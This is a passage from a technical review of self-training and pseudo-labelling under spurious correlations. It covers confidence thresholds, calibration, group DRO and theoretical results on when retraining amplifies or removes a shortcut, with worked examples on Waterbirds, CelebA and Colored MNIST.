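Average accuracy rose with the confidence threshold on all five datasets. On CelebA, however, the worst group's accuracy fell, because the network was more likely to be wrong about examples in that group when it was more confident. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds, though seldom by much, and fell at others. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised worst-group accuracy from 65% to 75%, but it raised the next-worst group's accuracy from 77% to 95%, so the gap between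 them grew from 12 to 20 points.

In the X-ray dataset, the worst group tends to be patients who have fluid around the lung but no support device. Doctors treat the condition with chest drains, so these patients may be the ones not yet diagnosed or treated. A threshold that improves average accuracy may therefore do little for the cases where a correct prediction would be most useful.

A different confidence score did not solve the problem. Jones and colleagues also ran each network ten times with dropout and treated a prediction as confident if its probability varied little between runs. The results followed a similar pattern but were slightly worse.

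### Why accuracy can fall as confidence rises

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the *margin*, which is the confidence of a prediction, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. For two classes, they convert the model's highest class probability $p$ into a confidence of

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% gives a confidence of 0, and 98.2% gives 2. This spreads out the high probabilities without changing their order.

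At a threshold $\tau$ on this scale, the classifier keeps right predictions with margins of at least $\tau$ and wrong ones with margins of at most $-\tau$. It discards everything in between. If $F(m)$ is the share of examples with a margin of at most $m$, the accuracy of the kept predictions is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Raising the threshold discards some right and some wrong predictions. Accuracy improves if it removes a larger fraction of the wrong ones.

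Proposition 1 in the paper gives conditions under which accuracy moves in only one direction. The distribution of margins must be symmetric and *left-log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of $F$ is concave to the left of the mean. The accumulated share of examples then grows by a smaller percentage with each step from the far left towards the mean. Bell curves satisfy this condition, and so do some distributions with two peaks.

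If both conditions hold, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy when at least half of the predictions are right at full coverage, and never improves it when fewer than half are. The same classifier can be in the first case on the whole dataset and in the second within one group. This fits CelebA, where accuracy in the worst group started below 50%.

A group that is more than 50% accurate at full coverage can still lose accuracy as the confidence threshold rises if its margin distribution is lopsided. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst group started above 50%, but its margins had a long tail of confident mistakes, and its accuracy first rose with the threshold and then fell. The proposition does not cover this pattern.

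### A worked example

Two features are enough to reproduce the effect. Let the label $y$ and the spurious sign $s$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let them be independent, as the bird and the background are in the target data. The classifier receives a core feature $x_1$ and a spurious feature $x_2$:

$$x_1 = y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = s + \varepsilon_2$$

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.2. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a similar model to study classifiers that specialise in one group.

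A classifier with a strong shortcut gives the spurious feature twice the weight of the core feature. It computes $z = x_1 + 2x_2$, predicts the sign of $z$, and uses $|z|$ as its confidence. The margin $yz$ has mean $1 + 2 = 3$ in the aligned group, where $s = y$, and mean $1 - 2 = -1$ in the conflicting group, where $s = -y$. Its variance within each group is $0.2 \times (1^2 + 2^2) = 1$, so the margins are distributed as $N(3,1)$ and $N(-1,1)$, respectively.

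The table shows the effect of raising the threshold from 0 to 2. The middle columns give shares of all examples in each row, before selection.

| Group | Accuracy at threshold 0 | Kept and right at threshold 2 | Kept and wrong at threshold 2 | Accuracy at threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 99.9% | 84.13% | 0.00% | 100.0% |
| Conflicting | 15.9% | 0.13% | 15.87% | 0.8% |
| Both | 57.9% | 42.13% | 7.93% | 84.2% |

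The threshold discards half of the examples and raises the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 57.9% to 84.2%, but it cuts accuracy in the conflicting group from 15.9% to 0.8%. The classifier labels a conflicting example correctly with a confidence of at least 2 only when the noise is three or more standard deviations above the mean, while noise one or more standard deviations below the mean is enough for an equally confident wrong label.

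At threshold 0, 92.0% of the pseudo-labels agree with $s$. At threshold 2, 99.9% do, because nearly all the exceptions are the 0.13% of conflicting examples that the classifier labels correctly. The kept labels are more accurate than the full set, but they also follow the spurious feature more closely.

Average accuracy rises partly because the classifier keeps 84% of the aligned group but only 16% of the conflicting group. Jones and colleagues compare confidence thresholds with a reference that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but chooses them without regard to group. In this example, the reference would raise accuracy in the conflicting group to 42.2%. They prove that a confidence threshold cannot beat the reference in the worst group if the two groups' margins have the same log-concave shape and differ only by a shift, as they do here. The trained networks in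 their experiments also did substantially worse than the reference.

The example also shows that calibration on the source data does not carry over to the target data. Suppose that in the source data $s$ agrees with $y$ 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds. A prediction with $|z| = 2$ is then right 95.0% of the time. A classifier calibrated on the source data would give it 95% confidence, so a cut-off of 2 matches the usual threshold of $\tau = 0.95$. In the target data, the same prediction is right 50.5% of the time. Over all kept labels, accuracy is 99.0% in the source data and 84.2% in the target data.

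### What recalibration can change

Temperature scaling cannot repair these labels. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class. This is normally an advantage, because calibrating the model doesn't reduce its accuracy, but it also means that a gull labelled as a landbird keeps that label at any confidence.

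With two classes, temperature scaling also leaves the order of confidences unchanged. Jones and colleagues show that such rescaling does not affect the relation between coverage and accuracy. At a fixed threshold $\tau$, lowering every example's confidence admits fewer pseudo-labels, but raising $\tau$ instead could have selected the same ones.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing real classifiers with one that ranks all its right predictions above all its wrong ones. In the paper's worked example, 57.9% of predictions are right, so a perfect ranking could keep half of the examples without a mistake. The actual accuracy at that coverage is 84.2%, a gap of 15.8 points. The paper divides the gap into five parts, including ranking errors and distribution shift, and finds that monotone recalibration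 does little to improve the ranking. Closing the gap requires a score that reorders the predictions, such as one that compares several models or uses richer features.

Even calibration on the target data would not protect the conflicting group. Suppose an engineer somehow had enough target labels to calibrate the example classifier perfectly on that data. Its predictions would then reach 95% confidence only at $|z| = 3.47$. It would keep 16% of the examples, and 97.9% of the kept labels would be right. But among the few conflicting examples it kept, fewer than one label in a thousand would be right. Confidence would match accuracy only on average, and almost all the kept examples would be aligned.

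### Calibration in more than one group or domain

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) approaches this problem from the study of fairness. If a bank gives every member of a community that community's average probability of repaying a loan, its predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, but they put the members most likely to repay at a disadvantage by underestimating them. The paper therefore proposes *multicalibration*, which requires approximate calibration within every sufficiently large group in a chosen collection, including overlapping groups. A program of limited complexity must be able to tell from the input whether an example belongs to a given group.

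Such a collection could include photographs that show webbed feet and a forest, if a program can recognise both. But membership in the group of all waterbirds on land depends on the true label. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that when outcomes are uncertain, it is unreasonable to demand accuracy on a group that can be identified only after the outcome is known. If a bird is too small to recognise, even the best possible classifier will sometimes be confidently wrong about it. Multicalibration can expose mistakes that a better use of the image would avoid, but it needs labelled examples of the groups.

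Checking calibration in several domains gives stronger evidence about whether a model uses a shortcut. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on a feature whose relationship to illness differs between the hospitals.

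Wald and colleagues prove that, when features are normally distributed, a linear classifier calibrated in enough domains gives no weight to the spurious features. There must be more than twice as many domains as spurious features, so one such feature requires at least three domains, and the domains must differ enough from one another. A classifier calibrated on one source dataset meets neither condition. Adding the target data does not help, because checking calibration there requires the labels that self-training is meant to replace. The classifier must also be accurate, since a model that always predicts the overall frequency of illness is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones.

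### Equalising accuracy before selecting

Jones and colleagues' remedy is to make the classifier similarly accurate in every group before applying a threshold. They use *group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Instead of the average loss, group DRO minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest:

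$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. Lower loss in the aligned groups cannot offset a high loss among waterbirds on land.

When networks were trained with group DRO, worst-group accuracy rose consistently with the threshold on all five datasets. It rose at about the same rate as the reference that ignores groups, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The worst group's margins also became much more like the average, even though group DRO does not directly control the distribution of margins. Accuracy fell in two MultiNLI groups at very low coverage, but when Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples in those groups, they found that 17 had incorrect human labels.

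Equal group accuracy is useful under distribution shift because a shift that changes only the proportions of the groups leaves accuracy within each group the same at any fixed threshold. Octadion and colleagues observed the equivalent for conformal prediction. As they reduced the agreement between the spurious feature and the label from 95% to 50%, the share of sets containing the right label in the worst group moved by at most 3.7 points. This stability would not hold if the waterbirds on land also began to look different.

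Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone must identify the spurious feature in advance and record it. It also does not always equalise accuracy across groups. When Octadion and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with it, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to 73.8% on Waterbirds but only from 39.6% to 47.0% on CelebA. Earlier published results for the method were 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. At a worst-group accuracy of 47.0%, raising the threshold may still do harm.

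Octadion and colleagues prefer to set a separate threshold for each group. This raised the share of sets containing the right label for waterbirds on land from 51% to 85% without retraining the model. In most cases it worked almost as well when a second classifier predicted the background, although setting the thresholds still required labelled examples. But the average set for that group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels. With only two classes, a set containing both is certain to include the right one but gives no information about which it is. Self-training needs a single label, and separate thresholds do not make the predicted label more accurate. In the worked example, no threshold for the conflicting group would raise its accuracy above the initial 15.9%.

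### Correct labels from a skewed sample

Selection can also favour a shortcut in ways that don't depend on wrong labels. Suppose the classifier in the worked example gives the core feature weight 2 and the spurious feature weight 1, so that $z = 2x_1 + x_2$. The aligned margins are still $N(3,1)$, but the conflicting margins are now $N(1,1)$. At threshold 0, accuracy is 99.9% in the aligned group, 84.1% in the conflicting group and 92.0% overall.

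At threshold 2, the classifier again keeps 84% of the aligned examples and 16% of the conflicting ones. This time 99.9% of the kept labels are right, including 99.2% of those in the conflicting group, so the selection is almost perfect by the usual measure.

But $s$ agrees with the true label in 84% of the selected examples, compared with half of the target data as a whole. The confidence threshold has brought back much of the spurious correlation that was absent from the target data. Training on this set can push a student toward using $s$ even though hardly any of the labels are wrong. Whether the student relies on $s$ more than its teacher did depends on the retraining.

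The skew arises because confidence depends on both how reliable each feature is and how well the features agree. When the background suggests a different class from the bird, its contribution to the logit partly cancels the bird's instead of adding to it, so the classifier is less confident even if it chooses correctly. Any positive weight on the spurious feature has this effect. *Unequal Uncertainty (2025)*, which concerns decisions about people, similarly warns that model uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstaining on uncertain cases can widen existing disparities.

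Experiments on data with human labels support this. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied ways of choosing a smaller training set from ten datasets with spurious correlations. One score they tested measures the distance between a model's class probabilities and the true label, so the model classifies low-scoring examples correctly and confidently. Another uses only the uncertainty of the prediction, as a confidence threshold does. In the five datasets they compared in detail, both scores were much better than chance at separating examples that conflict with the spurious correlation from those that align with it.

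Dharmasiri and colleagues trained a network on the easiest 40% of Waterbirds, the examples with the lowest scores on the first measure, and it reached 30.2% worst-group accuracy. A random 40% gave 58.2%, and the 40% with the highest scores gave 74.6%. Keeping the easiest examples was worse than random selection on nine of the ten datasets. Unlike the target data in the worked example, these training sets already contained spurious correlations before selection, so the experiment shows that selection can strengthen a correlation, but not that it can create one.

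The exception was CelebA, where training on the easiest examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.0%, against 58.9% for a random selection. Jones and colleagues found that accuracy in the worst group fell as confidence rose on this same dataset. Easy examples with correct labels can therefore make good training data even on a dataset where a model's confident labels are especially unreliable for one group.

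## When retraining strengthens the shortcut and when it removes it

A student trained on a teacher's pseudo-labels may rely on the background more than the teacher did, less, or not at all. The outcome depends largely on how much the teacher relied on it.

### What counts as amplification

*Amplification* is an increase, through self-training, in how much a model relies on a spurious feature. To make this exact, take a target example with core part $x_1$ and spurious part $x_2$, and swap in the spurious part $x_2'$ of another target example chosen at random. The reliance of a classifier $f$ is the probability that its prediction changes:

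$$R(f) = \Pr\left[f(x_1, x_2) \ne f(x_1, x_2')\right]$$

In Waterbirds, this would mean pasting each bird onto another photograph's background and counting how often the predicted class changes. Self-training has amplified the shortcut if $R$ is higher for the student than for the teacher.

By this definition, neither lower accuracy nor higher confidence is enough to establish amplification. Accuracy can fall for other reasons, and scaling up a linear classifier's weights raises its confidence but leaves its predictions, and therefore $R$, unchanged. With one core and one spurious feature, only the ratio of the two weights affects the predictions.

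### One round of retraining

The two-feature classifier $z = x_1 + 2x_2$ has a spurious-to-core weight ratio of 2. Suppose it labels unlimited target data, and a student learns from those labels by least squares, with no source data. The student's weights minimise the average squared difference between $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the pseudo-label $\hat{y}$, which is $+1$ or $-1$.

Across the whole target set the two features are uncorrelated and vary equally, so each of the student's weights is proportional to the average product of that feature and the pseudo-label:

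$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}x_1] = 0.207, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{y}x_2] = 0.939$$

The student's ratio is therefore about 4.5. With a threshold of 2, the features are correlated among the kept examples, and least squares on those examples gives a ratio of 2.7. The table also shows the result when the teacher starts with the weights swapped, as $z = 2x_1 + x_2$.

| Classifier | Spurious weight ÷ core weight | Accuracy in conflicting group | Target accuracy |
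|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with a strong shortcut | 2.00 | 15.9% | 57.9% |
| Its student, all pseudo-labels | 4.54 | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| Its student, threshold 2 | 2.67 | 9.5% | 54.6% |
| Teacher with a weak shortcut | 0.50 | 84.1% | 92.0% |
| Its student, all pseudo-labels | 0.22 | 95.6% | 97.6% |
| Its student, threshold 2 | 0.37 | 90.5% | 95.2% |

In both cases, the feature with more weight gains by the same factor. Without a threshold, a second round takes the strong shortcut from 4.5 to about 20 and target accuracy to 50.4%, close to the accuracy of the spurious feature alone. A teacher with equal weights would produce a student with equal weights, because the two features would then be interchangeable in this example. That teacher is right on about 75% of the target data, so retraining here switches from strengthening the shortcut to weakening it when the teacher's target accuracy rises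 above about 75%.

The threshold slows the change without reversing it. It mostly keeps examples on which the two features agree, and among those the weaker feature also predicts the pseudo-label fairly well. With the strong shortcut, the core feature's underlying sign matches 57.9% of all the pseudo-labels but 84.2% of the kept ones, so training on the kept ones reduces the student's reliance on that feature less. With the weak shortcut, the same selection helps preserve the student's reliance on the spurious feature. Although almost all the kept labels are then correct, the student improves less than it would have by training on all the pseudo-labeled examples.

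These figures assume that the two features are equally strong and equally noisy, and that the groups are the same size. They also depend on the use of least squares, which cannot fit hard labels exactly. Kumar and colleagues showed that an unregularised student with a logistic loss could copy the teacher, in which case retraining would change nothing.

Leaving out the source data also makes the effect larger. Suppose the student trains on equal amounts of pseudo-labelled target data and source data with correct human labels, where the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Without a threshold, the strong shortcut's ratio still rises, but to 2.7 rather than the 4.5 it reaches without source data.

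A least-squares classifier trained on that source data alone would have a ratio of only 0.46, well below the tipping point. A model would start at 2 only if something else made it rely more on the spurious feature, for example if the background were easier to extract than the bird.

### Random errors, confirmation bias and collapse

The teacher with the strong shortcut mislabels 42.1% of the target data. Suppose instead that someone took the true labels and flipped 42.1% of them at random. If each label has the same probability $p$ of being flipped, whatever the input, the noisy labels $\tilde{y}$ satisfy

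$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{y}x] = (1-2p)\,\mathbb{E}[yx]$$

Both weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratio is the same as with perfect labels. In the target data that ratio is zero, because the spurious feature is unrelated to the true label. With enough examples, a student trained on the randomly flipped labels would reach 98.7% accuracy, while one trained on the teacher's labels, which are wrong equally often, reaches 52.0%.

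Theory that assumes random errors can be too optimistic about whether retraining removes a shortcut. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025), for example, analyses a model that first learns from labels flipped with a fixed probability below one half, then retrains on its own predictions over several rounds. The flips don't depend on the input, so a model can correct them by averaging over many examples.

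*Confirmation bias* is a broader problem than amplification. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define it as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. This can happen without a distribution shift and without a feature that the errors share. They studied it on ordinary image benchmarks, and their main remedy was *mixup*, which trains the network on weighted averages of two images and their labels. With 4,000 labelled images, mixup cut the error rate from 11.40% to 7.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.54% to 41.80% on CIFAR-100.

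Mixup still left an error rate of 32.10% with only 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, so Arazo and colleagues also required a minimum number of human-labelled images in every batch. Both remedies are less suited to removing a shortcut. Averaging two photographs mixes the backgrounds along with the birds, so it doesn't show the network which of them determines the label. The extra human labels would come from the source data, which contain the spurious correlation.

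*Collapse* occurs when a model assigns almost everything to one or a few classes. Arazo and colleagues addressed it separately from confirmation bias by penalizing average predictions that depart from the expected class proportions. They needed this penalty early in training, when a mostly wrong network can lower its loss by giving every image the same label. Amplifying a shortcut can leave the class proportions unchanged. In the two-feature example, half of the pseudo-labels are $+1$ at every ratio of weights, so a student can rely entirely on the spurious feature and still predict both classes equally often.

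Self-training can also strengthen wrong groupings that don't come from a shortcut. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a paper on medical images, finds that a shift can merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged cluster. For instance, if blur makes two kinds of tissue look alike, a model may become more certain that they are the same without relying on any spurious feature.

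### A proof that self-training can remove a shortcut

Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, self-training drives the weight on the spurious features to zero. This is surprising because the target data are unlabeled and neither the loss nor the algorithm includes anything specifically to reduce that weight.

Their classifier is linear. It gives an example the score

$$w \cdot x = w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2$$

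and predicts class $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign. The first term is the *core score* and the second the *spurious score*. In the target data, the spurious features follow a bell curve centred on zero with covariance matrix $\Sigma_2$, whatever the label. The spurious score therefore also has mean zero, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies $\sigma^2 = w_2^\top \Sigma_2 w_2$. Less reliance on the spurious features means a smaller $\sigma$.

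The loss is the average over the target data of

$$\ell(w \cdot x) = e^{-|w \cdot x|}$$

The loss is 1 for an example on the decision boundary and falls towards 0 as the score moves away from the boundary in either direction. Chen and colleagues use it instead of the prediction's entropy because it is easier to analyse and has the same shape up to a constant factor. They rescale the weights to length 1 after every gradient step, since otherwise the classifier could reduce the loss just by making all its weights larger.

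Minimising the loss $e^{-|w \cdot x|}$, which contains no pseudo-labels, is equivalent to one form of pseudo-labelling. Let $w^t$ be the current weights and $\hat{y} = \operatorname{sgn}(w^t \cdot x)$ the current pseudo-label. Ordinary training on that label would use the loss $e^{-\hat{y}\,(w \cdot x)}$. At $w = w^t$, $\hat{y}\,(w \cdot x)$ equals $|w \cdot x|$, so the two losses have the same value and gradient. A model that relabels the data after every gradient step therefore follows the same path as one that minimises $e^{-|w \cdot x|}$. The equivalence is no longer exact if the model takes many steps before relabelling.

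### Why confident examples reduce the spurious weight

A wider spread of spurious scores can lower or raise the loss, depending on the core score. The table gives an example's loss at a fixed core score, averaged over all possible values of its spurious score.

| Core score | Average loss at $\sigma = 0.5$ | Average loss at $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 |

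The prediction for an example with a core score of 0 depends only on its spurious score, so doubling $\sigma$ moves the example further from the boundary and lowers its loss. An example with a core score of 3 is already far from the boundary. Adding 1 to its score lowers the loss from 0.050 to 0.018, but subtracting 1 raises it to 0.135. The increase is larger than the reduction, so spread around 3 raises the average loss. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the loss curve is convex on either side of zero.

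Examples with a strong core signal therefore push the spurious weight down, and examples with a weak one push it up. Neither effect depends on the true labels. Chen and colleagues use two counterexamples to show how the upward push can outweigh the downward one.

The simplest case is a classifier that ignores the core feature, so that $w_1 = 0$. Every example then has a core score of 0, and increasing the spurious weight lowers the loss on all of them. Such a classifier would do very badly on the target data, so requiring a low average loss at the start might seem to rule the problem out.

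Their second counterexample shows that this is not enough. Most examples have a very large core score, and a few have a core score near zero. The average loss is small, but the high-scoring examples have almost no influence because the loss is nearly flat at large scores. At a core score of 10, for instance, doubling $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the loss by only 0.00002. A single example with a core score of 0 would outweigh about 7,500 examples with a score of 10. Self-training then increases the spurious weight even though the classifier labels nearly every example correctly.

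### The conditions and the theorem

Chen and colleagues exclude these cases by making two assumptions. One is that the core features in the target data form well-separated clusters, each with a single peak and neither too wide nor too narrow. Formally, the distribution is a mixture of *log-concave* and *log-smooth* distributions, so its density cannot change too abruptly. Some examples therefore lie between the very confident ones and the boundary, where they can still influence the weights.

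The other assumption sets three conditions on the source classifier. Its weight vector has length 1, and the core part of that vector must have length at least 1/2 ($\lVert w_1 \rVert_2 \ge 1/2$). The variance of its spurious score must be below a small constant. Chen and colleagues suggest 0.03 or less, depending on the shape of the clusters, which means a standard deviation of at most about 0.17, well below the values in the table above. Finally, the classifier's loss on the unlabelled target data must already be small compared with the share of examples in the smallest cluster.

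Theorem 3.1 then states that, with sufficiently small gradient steps, the length of the spurious weight vector falls to any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$ within $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps. With a finite sample, this holds with probability $1-\delta$ given

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

unlabelled examples. Halving the permitted spurious weight thus takes up to 16 times as many examples, but only a fixed number of extra steps.

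If the average loss is small, few examples can have a core score near zero. Because the density of core scores changes gradually, there must be many more examples at moderate distances from the boundary. These push the spurious weight $w_2$ down strongly enough to outweigh the few examples near zero that push it up, so a gradient step shrinks $w_2$. The core weights do not shrink enough for the rescaling to undo this, so the new classifier still satisfies the assumptions and the argument applies again at the next step.

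The theorem bounds the weight on the spurious features but not the final accuracy. A classifier could stop using the background and still separate the kinds of bird poorly. For the special case of a single core feature that follows a bell curve within each class, Chen and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently accurate source classifier converges to the best possible one.

The theorem also assumes no confidence threshold, so every target example contributes to the loss. The effect of adding a threshold is hard to predict from the proof, because it would discard examples near the boundary, including many that increase the spurious weight, but would also favour examples on which the core and spurious features agree.

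The theorem is also limited by its assumption that the spurious features follow a bell curve centred on zero. Many examples then have almost no spurious signal, so a classifier that relies on the spurious features is always uncertain about some predictions. The theorem therefore covers a case in which the unlabelled data already favour the core features. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the backgrounds form two separate clusters, so a classifier that relies on them can place almost every photograph far from its decision boundary and have a low loss.

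### Experiments on portraits and digits

Chen and colleagues then tested the theory on neural networks, for which none of these assumptions strictly holds.

| Dataset | Trained on source data | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81% | 88% |
| Colored MNIST, ten classes, correlation 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
| Colored MNIST, ten classes, correlation 0.97 | 72% | 67% |
| Colored MNIST, two classes | 94% | 96% |

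All figures are accuracy on target data. In the CelebA task, the network had to predict gender and hair colour was the spurious feature, the reverse of the usual setup. All the men in the source data were blond and none of the women were. The target data were about 57,000 unlabelled portraits with the dataset's natural correlation, in which blond people are mostly women. The network kept training on the labelled source portraits during self-training. In a random sample of the portraits whose predictions self-training corrected, most showed blond women, men who were not blond, and people with hats or unusual hairstyles.

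The results on the ten-class digits are the clearest evidence that the starting model matters. Self-training raised target accuracy by 9 points when the correlation between colour and digit was 0.95, but lowered it by 5 points when the correlation was 0.97. The source classifier in the 0.97 case scored 98% on held-out source data, so it would have looked excellent to anyone without target labels.

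For the two-class digits, Chen and colleagues also measured how much the network relied on colour. They coloured each greyscale test digit in 1,000 different ways and compared the network's scores. After self-training, for 9,251 of the 10,000 test digits, the digit's scores varied less with colour and their average was further from the decision boundary on the same side.

It also explains which predictions changed. Self-training tended to move each digit's prediction to the side of the decision boundary where its average score across colours already lay. It therefore corrected digits that had been misclassified only because of their colour, and introduced errors on digits that had been right only because of their colour. In total, 349 predictions changed from wrong to right and 86 from right to wrong. With a worse source classifier, more digits would start with an average score on the wrong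 side.

A separate simulation with a confidence threshold used two core and two spurious features, and trained the student for 50 passes between relabellings. Target accuracy rose from 95.9% to 97.5%, the best possible, and the spurious weights fell from 0.33 to zero, much as they did with entropy minimisation. But the threshold discarded only examples with scores between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, which means it kept any example with confidence above 52.5%. The result is weak evidence of how the usual 95% threshold would behave, or of what a threshold does when the starting model is poor.

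Chen and colleagues also varied how often the network relabelled the ten-class digits at a correlation of 0.95, trying 3 rounds of 100 passes through the data, 6 rounds of 50 and 30 rounds of 10. Accuracy rose in every case, but entropy minimisation, which in effect relabels at every step, reached a higher accuracy in the same time. Frequent relabelling seems to speed up a correction already under way, but it was a suspected cause of harm in the experiments on real-world shifts by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues.

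### How good a start is good enough

The theorem requires a "decently accurate" source classifier, which is hard to apply in practice because an engineer without target labels cannot measure target accuracy. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) criticises the theorem for this, calling its setting and its demand for an accurate source model impractical. The criticism slightly overstates the assumptions, since the theorem allows the spurious feature to be present in the target data as long as it is unrelated to the label, but the engineer still has no easy way to check the starting model.

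No single level of accuracy separates good starts from bad ones. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, studied a similar linear model in which the spurious features predict the source label perfectly. Let $\gamma$ be the distance of each class from the boundary along the core direction, $\sigma_{\text{sp}}$ the standard deviation of each spurious feature in the target data, and $d_{\text{sp}}$ the number of spurious features. A classifier trained only on source data then has a target accuracy of

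$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}\sqrt{d_{\text{sp}}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Garg and colleagues prove that self-training from this classifier reaches near-perfect target accuracy if $\gamma \ge \sigma_{\text{sp}}$. If $\gamma < \sigma_{\text{sp}}/2$ and $\sigma_{\text{sp}} \ge 1$, it ends up close to random guessing.

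With 20 spurious features and $\sigma_{\text{sp}} = 1$, the source classifier has a target accuracy of 59% when the core distance is 1, and self-training succeeds. When the distance is 0.5, the source classifier's accuracy is 52%, and self-training made it slightly worse in the paper's simulation. So a starting accuracy of 59% is enough here, although 72% was too low for the ten-class digits and the tipping point in the two-feature example was 75%.

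The linear models differ because the spurious feature is distributed differently. Garg and colleagues use a bell curve, as Chen and colleagues do, so a classifier that relies on the spurious features leaves many examples near the boundary. When the core signal is strong enough, the classifier can reduce its loss by relying more on that signal, from almost any starting weights. In the two-feature example, the spurious feature forms clusters as distinct as those of the core feature, so the starting weights alone determine which feature the student relies on more. Waterbirds, with its distinct water and land scenes, is closer to the two-feature example.

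Recent theory states the general requirement in terms of gradients. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, study models that adapt to unlabelled data as they arrive. Let $\psi$ be the loss that the model can compute without labels, such as entropy, and $\ell$ the loss it would have on the true labels. For all weights near the starting point, they assume that

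$$\langle \nabla\psi, \nabla\ell \rangle \ge \alpha\,\lVert \nabla\ell \rVert^2 - \zeta$$

with $\alpha > 0$ and $\zeta \ge 0$. Apart from an error allowance $\zeta$, a step that reduces the unlabelled loss must also reduce the true loss. From this and other assumptions, Zhou and colleagues derive how quickly a model can recover after a shift. They compare it with the nearby model that has the lowest unlabelled loss, because the lowest true loss may be out of reach.

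Chen and colleagues' theorem can be read as describing one case in which reducing the unlabelled loss moves the spurious weight in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues assume the alignment, and nobody can verify the condition without target labels because it contains the true loss.

A low unlabelled loss at the end of training also doesn't show whether retraining has removed the shortcut. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of the same entropy-based method on heavily blurred images that differed only in their random seed. The run with the lower final entropy (0.241 versus 0.247) was less accurate (34.6% versus 45.1%). Blur is a different kind of shift from a broken correlation, but the experiment shows that entropy can be a poor guide to which solution a model has found.

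### Repeated rounds and different group proportions

A model can lose features it needs over many rounds, even when the labels are correct and the distribution does not change. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses a linear regression that is repeatedly refitted to its own raw scores on fresh data. When there are more examples than features, each student reproduces its teacher exactly. The change in the two-feature example therefore comes from turning scores into hard labels, and would disappear if the student were trained on $z$ itself.

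With fewer examples than features, each refit loses information. Let $\tau$ be the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus 1. In the model that Wu and colleagues use, a direction in which the data have variance $s$ keeps on average a fraction

$$\frac{s}{s+\tau}$$

of its weight in each round. With twice as many features as examples, $\tau = 1$. After five rounds, a direction with variance 20 still has 78% of its original weight, but a direction with variance 2 has only 13%. Early rounds mostly remove noise and later ones mostly remove signal, so the error first falls and then rises. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with a moderate amount of label noise.

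Their model contains neither a shift nor a spurious feature, but it suggests another way that self-training could amplify a shortcut. If photographs differ more in their backgrounds than in the details of the birds, repeated refitting could shrink the weight on the birds while preserving the weight on the background. Stopping early would limit this effect but would not correct a shortcut that the first model already had.

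The mix of groups in the unlabelled data also affects whether retraining helps. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a strong pretrained student that learns from a weaker teacher's pseudo-labels. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority group's share of the teacher's labelled data and $\eta_u$ its share of the unlabelled data. With enough pseudo-labels, the student always improves on its teacher if the two shares are equal. If they differ, the gain shrinks as $(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$ grows, and the student may fail to improve.

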